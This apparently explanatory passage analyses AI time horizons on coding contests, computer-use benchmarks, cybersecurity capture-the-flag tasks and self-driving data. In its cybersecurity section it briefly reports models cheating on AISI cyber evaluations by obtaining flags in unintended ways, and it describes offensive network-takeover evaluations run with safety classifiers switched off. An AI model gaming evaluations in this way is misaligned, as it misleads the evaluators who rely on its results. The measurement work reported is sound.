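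In 2026, OpenAI's system also won the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest for 12 of the world's best programmers. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to compete in that division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

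There is no ICPC result for 2026. The organisers had planned the World Finals for November, according to Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

### Why contest results do not give a horizon

Contest scoreboards show when a team solved a problem, not how long it worked on it. According to the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025), the winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, had its first problem accepted after 19 minutes and its second after 20. The one-minute gap does not measure the time spent on the second problem, because the team's three members could work on different problems at the same time. The same team solved problem B after 53 minutes, while the University of Tokyo team solved it after 271. This does not show that B took the Tokyo team five times as long, because the teams probably tackled the problems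 in a different order.

The winners had 15 hours of working time between them, or about 80 minutes for each problem they solved. If each of the 12 problems counts as an 80-minute task, Gemini's 10 solutions would give a horizon of about eight and a half hours with a slope of 0.6, or about three hours with a slope of 1.37. OpenAI's perfect score would not give a finite horizon.

A fixed contest length also hides how long the hardest problems take people. At the 2026 AtCoder finals, two of the five problems remained unsolved by any human after seven hours, so we know only that they are very hard for people to solve in that time. Unlike open mathematical conjectures, these problems have known solutions, so the organisers could let the finalists continue after the contest and record how long they take. OpenAI's system needed about three hours for one problem, but time horizons are measured only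 in human hours.

The results also depend on how many attempts the AI makes. At the ICPC, OpenAI used GPT-5 to solve 11 problems and an experimental model to solve the last one, which took nine submissions. Ginsburg reports that a smaller model scored 291 points on the 2025 IOI problems after special training, too few for gold. The same model scored 468, enough for gold, when it could also generate, test and improve many solutions. A horizon would therefore have to specify how much computing power the system can use.

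The IOI also gives partial points, so a contestant with half the points may have solved half of the problems completely or earned half the points on each problem. Only the first case fits the definition of a 50% success rate.

### Contests without a right answer

AtCoder also runs heuristic contests, in which programs compete to find the best solutions to problems that are impractical to solve perfectly. In one, contestants planned a production process in which some machines make other machines. Heuristic problems resemble engineering work more closely than ordinary contest problems do, and contestants spend hours improving a single program.

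OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour heuristic final of 2025 but finished second to the programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI then won a four-hour production-planning contest against 804 people, at a cost of about $1,300. In the 2026 final, OpenAI's system beat all the human finalists, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people.

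These contests have no pass mark, so they do not directly give a success rate. A researcher could set a target, such as the score the median finalist reaches after ten hours. The share of contests in which an AI system reaches that target would then be its success rate on ten-hour tasks.

Another approach is to estimate how long people would need to match the AI's result. Dębiak told Understanding AI that he guessed at least a few more days for the 2026 heuristic problem, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If he is right, some of the world's best contestants would need several days to match the system, and METR's testers would probably need longer. But this is one person's guess about one problem, and a 50% horizon would require results on many.

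## Measuring horizons in computer and browser use

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate a computer with a mouse pointer and a keyboard, as a person does when filing an expense claim or returning a purchase online. They have to find the right page, read it, click in the right place and notice when something unexpected appears, whereas a programming contest gives the contestant the whole problem as text. In METR's July 2025 comparison, AI systems had far shorter time horizons in computer use than in software or mathematics. Developers have kept publishing computer-use scores since then, which makes it possible to test whether horizons keep growing in a domain that started far behind.

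### The two benchmarks

OSWorld, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong released in 2024, has 369 everyday tasks on a real desktop, usually Linux. The tasks use programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program and the LibreOffice office suite, and 101 of them involve more than one program.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes how computer-use agents are tested. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), with certain files and windows open. The agent receives a plain-language instruction and a screenshot, and responds with an action such as clicking or typing. It receives a new screenshot after each action and continues until it declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. A script then checks the final state of the machine, and the agent gets credit only if every check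 passes.

According to HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?*, WebArena has hundreds of tasks on realistic copies of websites, including an online shop, a forum and a site for storing code. METR's WebArena scores come from agents that read the text and structure behind each page, so the agents did not have to find buttons in an image. Many newer web agents, such as the one in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), receive screenshots along with the page's structure.

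### The estimate for spring 2025

For OSWorld, METR took human completion times from the demonstration lengths reported in the original paper. The median was about 112 seconds. People succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks, so METR divided every time by 0.7236, which raised the median to 155 seconds. For WebArena, METR extracted the times from published recordings and made no correction.

The time people need for a computer task depends on the software as well as the person. *OS-Omni* (2026) timed people on five operating systems. Tasks on macOS took the most actions (89 on average) but the least time (165 seconds). Android tasks needed about half as many actions but took 207 seconds, partly because people had to wait for apps to start and respond.

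The best OSWorld score in spring 2025 was 42.5%, by the system UI-TARS-1.5, according to Epoch AI. If every task took the corrected median time, METR's formula, with its assumed slope of 0.6, would convert that score to a horizon of 1.8 minutes. METR used the full spread of task lengths and found that horizons on the two benchmarks were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and mathematics, which puts them at a minute or two. They were doubling at about the same rate as in those fields.

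The 1.8-minute horizon is more reliable than the growth rate, because a score near 50% gives almost the same horizon with any slope. A slope of 1 instead of 0.6 would raise it to only 2.1 minutes. But *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best model in the original 2024 evaluation scored 12.24%, which implies a horizon of 16 seconds with a slope of 0.6 and 39 seconds with a slope of 1. The doubling time over the following year would then be 4.3 months with a slope of 0.6 and 7.2 months with a slope of 1.

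METR reported high uncertainty about OSWorld because it had only one overall score per system. The leaderboard also mixed systems with different helper programs, some of which used a second model just to locate things on the screen. Because half of the demonstrations lasted less than two minutes, the benchmark could not measure horizons much longer than that.

### What a two-year lag means

METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the leading domains. This matches a fiftyfold gap in time horizons, which is 5.6 doublings, or 22.6 months if horizons double every four months. At the same rate, a fortyfold gap is a lag of 21 months and a hundredfold gap is a lag of 27.

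This is the time computer use would need to reach software's spring 2025 level. It is not an estimate of when the two horizons would meet, because if both double every four months, software stays 50 times ahead.

The calculation gives a prediction that later scores can test. Four doublings from 1.8 minutes in spring 2025 would bring the horizon to about half an hour by August 2026. METR did not commit to this prediction because it could not tell whether domains with short horizons would catch up.

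### OSWorld scores since then

Epoch AI expected the best score to exceed 85% by the end of 2025, but progress was slower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% in September 2025, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks agents.

Anthropic announced on 25 February 2026 that its Sonnet models had gone from under 15% to 72.5% on OSWorld, according to CalcSnippets' *Claude's Computer Use Jump to 72.5 Percent on OSWorld*. This was 0.14 points above the human score, a difference of less than one task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human score by a wider margin in March, with 75.0%, according to Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*. Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives 78.7% for GPT-5.5 in April.

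By August, the best single model on the official leaderboard was Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%, and a system built by the company Intelligence Indeed had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. The table converts these scores into horizons, again treating every task as 155 seconds long.

| Date | System | Score | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
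| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% | 16 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Spring 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 1.8 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 4.7 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Sonnet model | 72.5% | 7.9 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 9.2 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 12 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
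| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 17 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 21 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| August 2026 | Intelligence Indeed's agent | 90.2% | 33 minutes | 12 minutes |

Between spring 2025 and Claude Fable 5, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months if the slope is 0.6, and about every seven and a half months if it is 1. OSWorld results alone don't determine which slope is right. The last two rows differ by only about 15 tasks, but at a slope of 0.6 that difference lengthens the horizon by more than half.

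The comparison with people is also imprecise because the human score comes from the original tasks. In July 2025 the benchmark's creators released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, which fixed more than 300 problems with unclear instructions and faulty checks. People might also score higher on the corrected tasks.

Epoch AI found further problems, which Digitalic summarises. Many tasks take fewer than ten steps. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely by typing commands and can use Python scripts as shortcuts in another 30%, so almost half may test programming more than screen use. About 10% depend on changing web data, and the maintainers keep updating the instructions, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Epoch AI thinks a near-perfect score would show that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux.

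High scores on OSWorld do not always carry over to other tests. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a small open-source model that scored 52.3% on OSWorld completed 5.7% of a new set of tasks, and another fell from 46.1% to 10.9%. GPT-5.4 held up much better, completing 68.3%. The small models may have learned the particular tasks or programs in OSWorld, while the strongest models may have a more general skill.

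### Tools, reliability and speed

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the computer. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 676 tasks on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and 73.7% with a harness called OpenClaw, which added a command line and ready-made instructions for common tasks. On tasks that none of these instructions covered, the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse with OpenClaw than without it.

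Across the whole benchmark, the best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times. A score averaged over attempts falls between these two figures and does not show the difference.

The same model can score differently with a different harness. Steel.dev, which compiles benchmark results, notes that Anthropic retested Claude Mythos Preview with a revised harness and replaced its earlier OSWorld result of 79.6%.

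Agents are usually faster than people on software tasks, but in computer use they have been much slower. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) report in *OSWorld-Human* that agents needed tens of minutes for tasks that take people a few. Calls to large models for planning and checking took up much of that time. Even the best of the 16 agents tested used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. On the longer and more specialised tasks in *OSExpert* (2026), agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts.

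### Tasks of an hour or more

In June 2026, OSWorld's creators replaced its short tasks with 108 that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times the original median (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *OSWorld 2.0*). Almost 70% take more than an hour. Trained annotators wrote about nine-tenths of the tasks after studying the software, online discussions and their own work.

In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's rules, collect receipts from an email account, match them to bank charges and find an employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the agent should claim. If a document is missing, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another AI model.

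A script checks each result against an average of 27 conditions, a small share of which an AI model judges. The full completion score is the share of tasks that meet every condition, and the partial score is the average credit earned across all tasks. The best configuration in the June study, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per fully completed task.

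The agents failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it, and rarely because they could not click or write code. Some tasks were also unsuited to agents that see a computer only in still images. On a travel website, for example, a moving pop-up had shifted by the time the agent tried to click its close button.

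### Why 72.6% is not a completion rate

OpenAI has since reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, counting partial credit. The comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%. Using Opus 4.8's 20.6% instead, which excludes partial credit, would greatly exaggerate the progress made in a few months.

Partial scores and full completion rates are easy to confuse. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 41.5%, its partial score, although the model fully completed only 8.3% of the tasks. Epoch AI charts only full completion and records partial scores separately. Some companies also publish results for only a subset of the tasks, as Steel.dev notes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

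Partial credit does not fit the definition of a time horizon, because an agent that meets 20 of the 27 conditions for an expense claim has still filed a wrong claim. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard gives some idea of how many tasks OpenAI's model might complete with its partial score of 72.6%. Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest setting had a partial score of 73.1% and completed 33.3% of the tasks, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 69.6% and completed 39.3%. If OpenAI's model completes a similar share, METR's formula gives it a horizon of roughly 35 to 50 minutes. Treating 72.6% as the completion rate would give about five hours.

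### Does success fall with length?

OSWorld 2.0 also provides the detailed results that METR lacked in 2025. Two annotators estimated a range of human times for each task, and Yuan and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by length. For each group, the table shows the share of tasks that each of two models completed. The last column shows the share that METR's formula predicts for a horizon of 8 minutes and a slope of 0.6, assuming typical times of 25, 65, 113, 150 and 230 minutes for the groups.

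| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% | 27% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 9% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The best-fitting slope is about 0.6 for GPT-5.5 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.7, close to METR's assumption and above its cut-off of 0.25. It is only about 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had about 15 successes or fewer, so each slope could be off by as much as 0.5.

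Yuan and colleagues are more sceptical, and think the horizon trend found in software transfers "only partially" to computer use. They compared human times with the average partial score of five models and found that tasks that take people over two hours were usually hard for agents too. But of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Length and difficulty are still linked, but the link is weakened by tasks that are short for people and nearly impossible for many agents, such as one with a moving pop-up.

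The original OSWorld adds some support for a slope near 0.6. With that slope, Claude Opus 4.8 has a horizon of 17 minutes based on its OSWorld score and 15 minutes based on its OSWorld 2.0 score, compared with 8 and 26 minutes with a slope of 1. The agreement at 0.6 may be partly luck, because the two benchmarks measured human time differently and only the original's times are adjusted for people who failed.

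### The horizon in 2026

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, gives the best basis for a current estimate. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, it completed 44.3% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks at its highest setting. Steel.dev lists 31.4% for a Snorkel run with the same setting. The figures may come from different releases of the benchmark, and Yuan and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within one release.

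With a slope of 0.6, these scores give horizons of 64 and 31 minutes. Slopes between 0.35 and 1 give horizons from 17 to 71 minutes. The annotators' time estimates add more uncertainty. If they were twice the true times, all of these horizons would be halved.

The prediction for August 2026 was about half an hour, so the 2025 trend held. The horizon was 16 seconds in April 2024 and has doubled roughly every three and a half to four months in the little more than two years since. With a slope of 1, the doubling time would be four to four and a half months. The slope matters much less here than with OSWorld alone, because the two benchmarks together cover tasks from a couple of minutes to several hours.

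The record ends there for now. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, for its main comparison. Only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so its results cannot extend the series.

Computer-use horizons have therefore grown about as fast as software horizons, but the gap hasn't closed. A horizon of 31 to 64 minutes is about what the best models had on software between late 2024 and early 2025, roughly a year and a half before Claude Opus 5. That delay is shorter than the two years METR estimated, but software horizons grew quickly in the meantime. If GPT-6 Astra's reported software horizon of a working week is right, it is still about 40 to 80 times as long as the computer-use horizon, almost the same ratio as in spring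 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out six weeks after Claude Opus 5, which explains only a small part of the difference.

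## Measuring horizons in cybersecurity tasks

Cybersecurity is the only field outside ordinary software engineering where researchers have more than once collected data specifically to estimate time horizons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, and Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, both timed security professionals for this purpose. The estimates for mathematics and computer use came from benchmarks that other people had built for other reasons.

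Most of the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the agent solves the task by retrieving the flag. Success is as clear-cut as in a programming contest, but the work is closer to METR's software tasks because the agent has to explore an unfamiliar system.

### How AISI estimates a horizon

AISI uses its own set of "narrow tasks", each testing a skill such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full set had 96 tasks in July 2026. They fall into four difficulty levels, from tasks for people with a technical background and little security experience to tasks that usually require ten years of experience in the field. To compare new models with old ones, AISI uses 70 of the tasks,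 only eight of which are at the top level.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how AISI calculates a time horizon from these tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, whereas METR usually reports the length for 50%. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

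AISI keeps the token limit low on purpose. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A fixed limit also makes old and new models comparable.

To estimate the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of only the models that were the most capable at each date. Because this leaves few models, AISI repeated the fit with each one left out in turn to see whether any single model determined the result. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

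### From eight months to less than five

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. AISI describes this as an acceleration, but the choice of starting date can also shorten the estimated doubling time, as it did on METR's software tasks.

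Two models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI could not say whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

It also could not estimate how long their horizons were. Only six tasks in the set take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. When a model never fails the longest tasks, its results don't show at what task length its success rate starts to fall.

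### Why an 80% horizon looks short

The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends on the slope. Under METR's formula, the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon if the slope is 0.6, and 2.6 times as long if the slope is 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would therefore correspond to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes at a slope of 0.6, or about 42 minutes at a slope of 1.

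Comparisons between fields are misleading without this conversion. METR put GPT-5's software horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, at 50% success. Sonnet 4.5, released within two months of GPT-5, has a cybersecurity horizon of 16 minutes, which makes the software horizon look more than eight times as long. After conversion, it is 1.7 to 3.3 times as long, and part of that gap may come from the difference between the two models or from AISI's token limit.

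Doubling times are easier to compare, because the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate if the slope stays constant. If newer models have steeper slopes, however, the 80% horizon grows faster. For example, one model might have a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, and its successor a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. The 50% horizon would then double once, while the 80% horizon would grow from 12 minutes to 46, almost two doublings.

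### More tokens, longer horizons

AISI explained in March 2026, in work with the security company Irregular, that giving models more tokens had rarely changed results because many lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a failure. Newer models make much better use of extra tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 narrow tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit. The later models also solved more of the hard tasks, and did so more consistently.

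The limit affects the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, compares human time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task. Agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for an hour-long task, and AISI's fitted relationship implies billions for a week of work. Doubling the human time multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2, though individual tasks vary widely around this average.

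AISI then recalculated the horizons with a limit of 50 million tokens. At the frontier, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The trend line for models released over the previous year became about 60% steeper. Applied to AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that would shorten it to 2.9 months, but this is only an illustration because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period.

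The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because it is longer than any task in the set as AISI described it in May. The two-hour figure is puzzling, because Mythos Preview had solved every task of eight hours or more under the same limit. The difference may arise because AISI gives the two-hour figure as a rough value for the frontier as a whole. Occasional failures on short tasks could also lower an 80% horizon, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks.

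As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog listed no later estimate of the cyber horizon, so the published trend does not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

### Independent studies

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) measured the first time horizons for cybersecurity by applying METR's method to five existing benchmarks, whose tasks would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and that horizon was doubling about every five months.

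The six-minute horizon was far below METR's software horizon at the time, perhaps in large part because of the human completion times used. Most of these were estimates, and Peters based many of the estimates on the times published with Cybench, one of the five benchmarks. He later agreed with a commenter that the Cybench times were hard to compare with other human completion times. He also gave each model only one attempt per task, as he notes in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025).

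Peters later helped found Lyptus Research, which repeated the study with people. In a recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research offered security professionals paid work on tasks matched to their skills. Ten professionals took part. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a second-hand summary, reports that the resulting set has 291 tasks, with records of completed attempts and time estimates that the professionals helped to calibrate. The professionals therefore did not time every task themselves.

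The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 each had a 50% horizon of about three hours with a limit of two million tokens. With a limit of ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon was 10.5 hours. The table compares the doubling times from all the studies.

| Study | Success rate | Models covered | Doubling time |
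|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | Previous five years | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Up to autumn 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

Over the longer period, Lyptus Research's doubling time is almost twice what Peters found a year earlier. The tasks, human times and models had all changed, so it is hard to say which change contributed most to the difference. For recent models, the doubling times from AISI and Lyptus Research differ by only a month, although the two used different tasks, experts and success rates. Both still rely heavily on capture-the-flag exercises, so a bias in such exercises would affect both estimates.

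### One long task instead of many short ones

Estimating a time horizon requires many tasks of different lengths. AISI has also tested models on a single long task, taking over a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence to gain full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

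AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. The table lists results for attempts with up to 100 million tokens. AISI retested Mythos Preview after receiving a newer version.

| Model | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 5 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 5 | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 5 | |
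| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |

Ten attempts are too few to tell the last three results apart. A model that finishes 3 runs in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 the range is about 26% to 88%. AISI also changed its figure for GPT-5.5, which it first gave as 2 in 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

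The results cannot replace a horizon either, because nobody knows whether The Last Ones is a typical 20-hour task. If it were, METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 would convert 3 successes in 10 to a horizon of 7.5 hours and 6 in 10 to 32 hours. GPT-5's uneven results on METR's tasks showed that success on one task, even over repeated attempts, may be a poor guide to success on others of the same length. AISI leaves its simulated networks out of its horizon estimates because it has only two.

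Counting steps does not solve the problem, because the average of 22 steps is partial credit, and a run that stops there has not completed the task. A run that gets stuck on one hard step also gives no evidence about how the model would do on later ones. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of AISI's other network, which simulates industrial equipment, so its failure did not show how it would handle the equipment. The newer version finished that network in 3 of 10 attempts.

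The long task does show that a token limit can hide much of what models can do. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed every time under the 2.5 million limit that AISI used for its trend.

### What the estimates leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building new tests with monitoring and real-time responses. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that testing only attacks leaves out the help AI gives defenders.

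These are good reasons not to read a cyber horizon as a forecast of successful attacks, but they don't invalidate it as a measurement of the tasks in the set. Adding defenders would change the tasks, and human experts would probably need longer too, so a horizon for defended systems would require new human times as well as new AI results.

Uncertainty in the human times threatens the estimates more directly. AISI timed experts on a minority of its tasks and has only a few timings for the six longest, which most influence the horizons of the best models. AISI argues that even imperfect timings measure difficulty more objectively than the alternatives. If it overestimated the human times for only the long tasks, progress would look faster than it was. Leaving out one model at a time would not reveal this error, because the same human times apply to every model.

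A success can also be false, because a model may obtain a flag in a way the evaluators did not intend. If that run stays in the results, the estimated horizon will be too long. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Finally, for one comparison of simulated networks, AISI had developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous behaviour) switched off to find out what the models themselves could do. Someone using the same models through a public service, with the filters on, would probably succeed less often.

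Filters matter much less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2026, AISI tested one such model, GLM-5.2, which did about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind has a horizon a little over half as long as the best closed model's. That estimate assumes steady growth, and AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

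## Turning distance between driver interventions into a time horizon

Driving has no clear moment of success like the captured flag in a cybersecurity challenge. A car keeps going until the trip ends or something goes wrong, and two hours on a motorway may be easier than ten minutes in a crowded city centre. Researchers therefore cannot sort driving into tasks of different lengths and count the successes. They can measure how often a self-driving system fails, usually by counting interventions, in which the person at the wheel takes over. Industry reports often call these disengagements.

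In its July 2025 comparison, METR treated an hour of driving without an intervention as a success on an hour-long task. It used driving time as the human completion time because a person takes about as long as the car to cover the same road.

### From a failure rate to a horizon

The conversion assumes that the system is equally likely to fail at every moment, as Ord first assumed for AI agents on other tasks. If interventions come every k hours on average, the chance of one during a very short stretch of driving is the length of the stretch divided by k. Now cut a drive of t hours into n equal stretches. The chance of getting through one of them is 1 − t/(nk), and the chance of getting through all of them is that number to the power n. As the stretches get shorter, the result approaches:

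chance of no intervention = exp(−t/k)

Setting this chance equal to a success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon:

horizon = k × ln(1/p)

The 50% horizon is k × ln 2, where k is the mean time between interventions, or about 69% of the mean. It is shorter than the mean because a few very long drives without an intervention pull the mean up. The 99% horizon is about 1% of the mean.

A hypothetical car drives 400 miles between interventions, half of those miles in cities at 30 mph and half on highways at 60 mph. The city miles take 6 hours 40 minutes and the highway miles 3 hours 20 minutes, so k is 10 hours. The 50% horizon is 6.9 hours and the 99% horizon is 6 minutes.

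### Why 50% is the wrong standard for driving

A car with a horizon of 6.9 hours needs a person to take over on about one half-hour trip in 20, or roughly once a fortnight for someone who commutes in it twice a day. The user of a software agent can discard a failed result and try again, but a failure on the road may be a collision, and nobody would ride without a driver in a car that completed only half of its long trips safely. The six-minute figure therefore gives a much better idea than the 6.9-hour one of how far this car is from driving alone.

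A high success rate also makes the estimate less dependent on the assumption of a constant failure rate, which is wrong for real roads. Suppose a system spends half its hours on difficult routes, with an intervention every 2 hours, and half on easy ones, with an intervention every 50 hours. In 100 hours it has 26 interventions, so k is 3.8 hours, and the formula gives a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours. If each drive stays on one kind of route, the true 50% horizon is 4.8 hours, because easy drives go much longer without an intervention. The 99% horizon is 2.3 minutes in both calculations, because only the average failure rate matters on a short drive.

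### METR's estimate from volunteer data

METR used data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) from the FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects reports from Tesla drivers. FSD steers, brakes and navigates, but the version Tesla sells to car owners requires the driver to watch the road. METR left out software versions with few city or highway miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted the distance between interventions to time at 30 and 60 mph. The horizon doubled about every 20 months (roughly 0.6 doublings a year).

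As with human times on other tasks, a wrong assumed speed changes every horizon by the same factor and doesn't affect the growth rate. But the average distance between interventions depends on the mix of roads. A car that needs help every 100 miles in cities and every 1,000 miles on highways would average 122 miles between interventions for a driver who does 80% of their miles in cities, and 357 miles for one who does 20%. METR weights cities and highways equally, which gives 182 miles for either driver.

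Equal weighting cannot correct for drivers who switch the system off before a junction it handles badly. METR acknowledged this bias, which makes the horizon too long. Drivers also take over for different reasons. The tracker counts an intervention as critical if the driver acted for safety, such as to avoid an accident or stop the car running a red light, and as non-critical if the car was in the wrong lane or driving discourteously. The volunteers make this judgement themselves at the time.

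Software can change within a version too. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla rewrote the highway part of version 12.5 at the end of September 2024, so an average for the whole version mixes two systems. It gives the tracker's city-only figure as 40 miles per critical intervention, up from 21. It also reports that Tesla has its own records, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, refuses to share them.

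METR considered the absence of Waymo a bigger problem than any of these biases. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel and was probably far ahead of Tesla. METR's other trends follow the best system at each date, but this one follows only Tesla's. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim, and Waymo did not publish the data needed for an estimate.

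### Tesla's newer versions

Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 the tracker showed about 340 miles between critical interventions for version 13.2.9, which Tesla had released in May. The figures jumped with version 14. Roth extracted the tracker's data up to June 2026 in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*. The table converts each version's mileage into time horizons, assuming equal city and highway miles at METR's speeds.

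| FSD version | Miles between critical interventions | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 3.1 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 12.5 | 273 | 4.7 hours | 4.1 minutes |
| 13.2 | 444 | 7.7 hours | 6.7 minutes |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 161 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 28 hours | 25 minutes |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 30 hours | 26 minutes |

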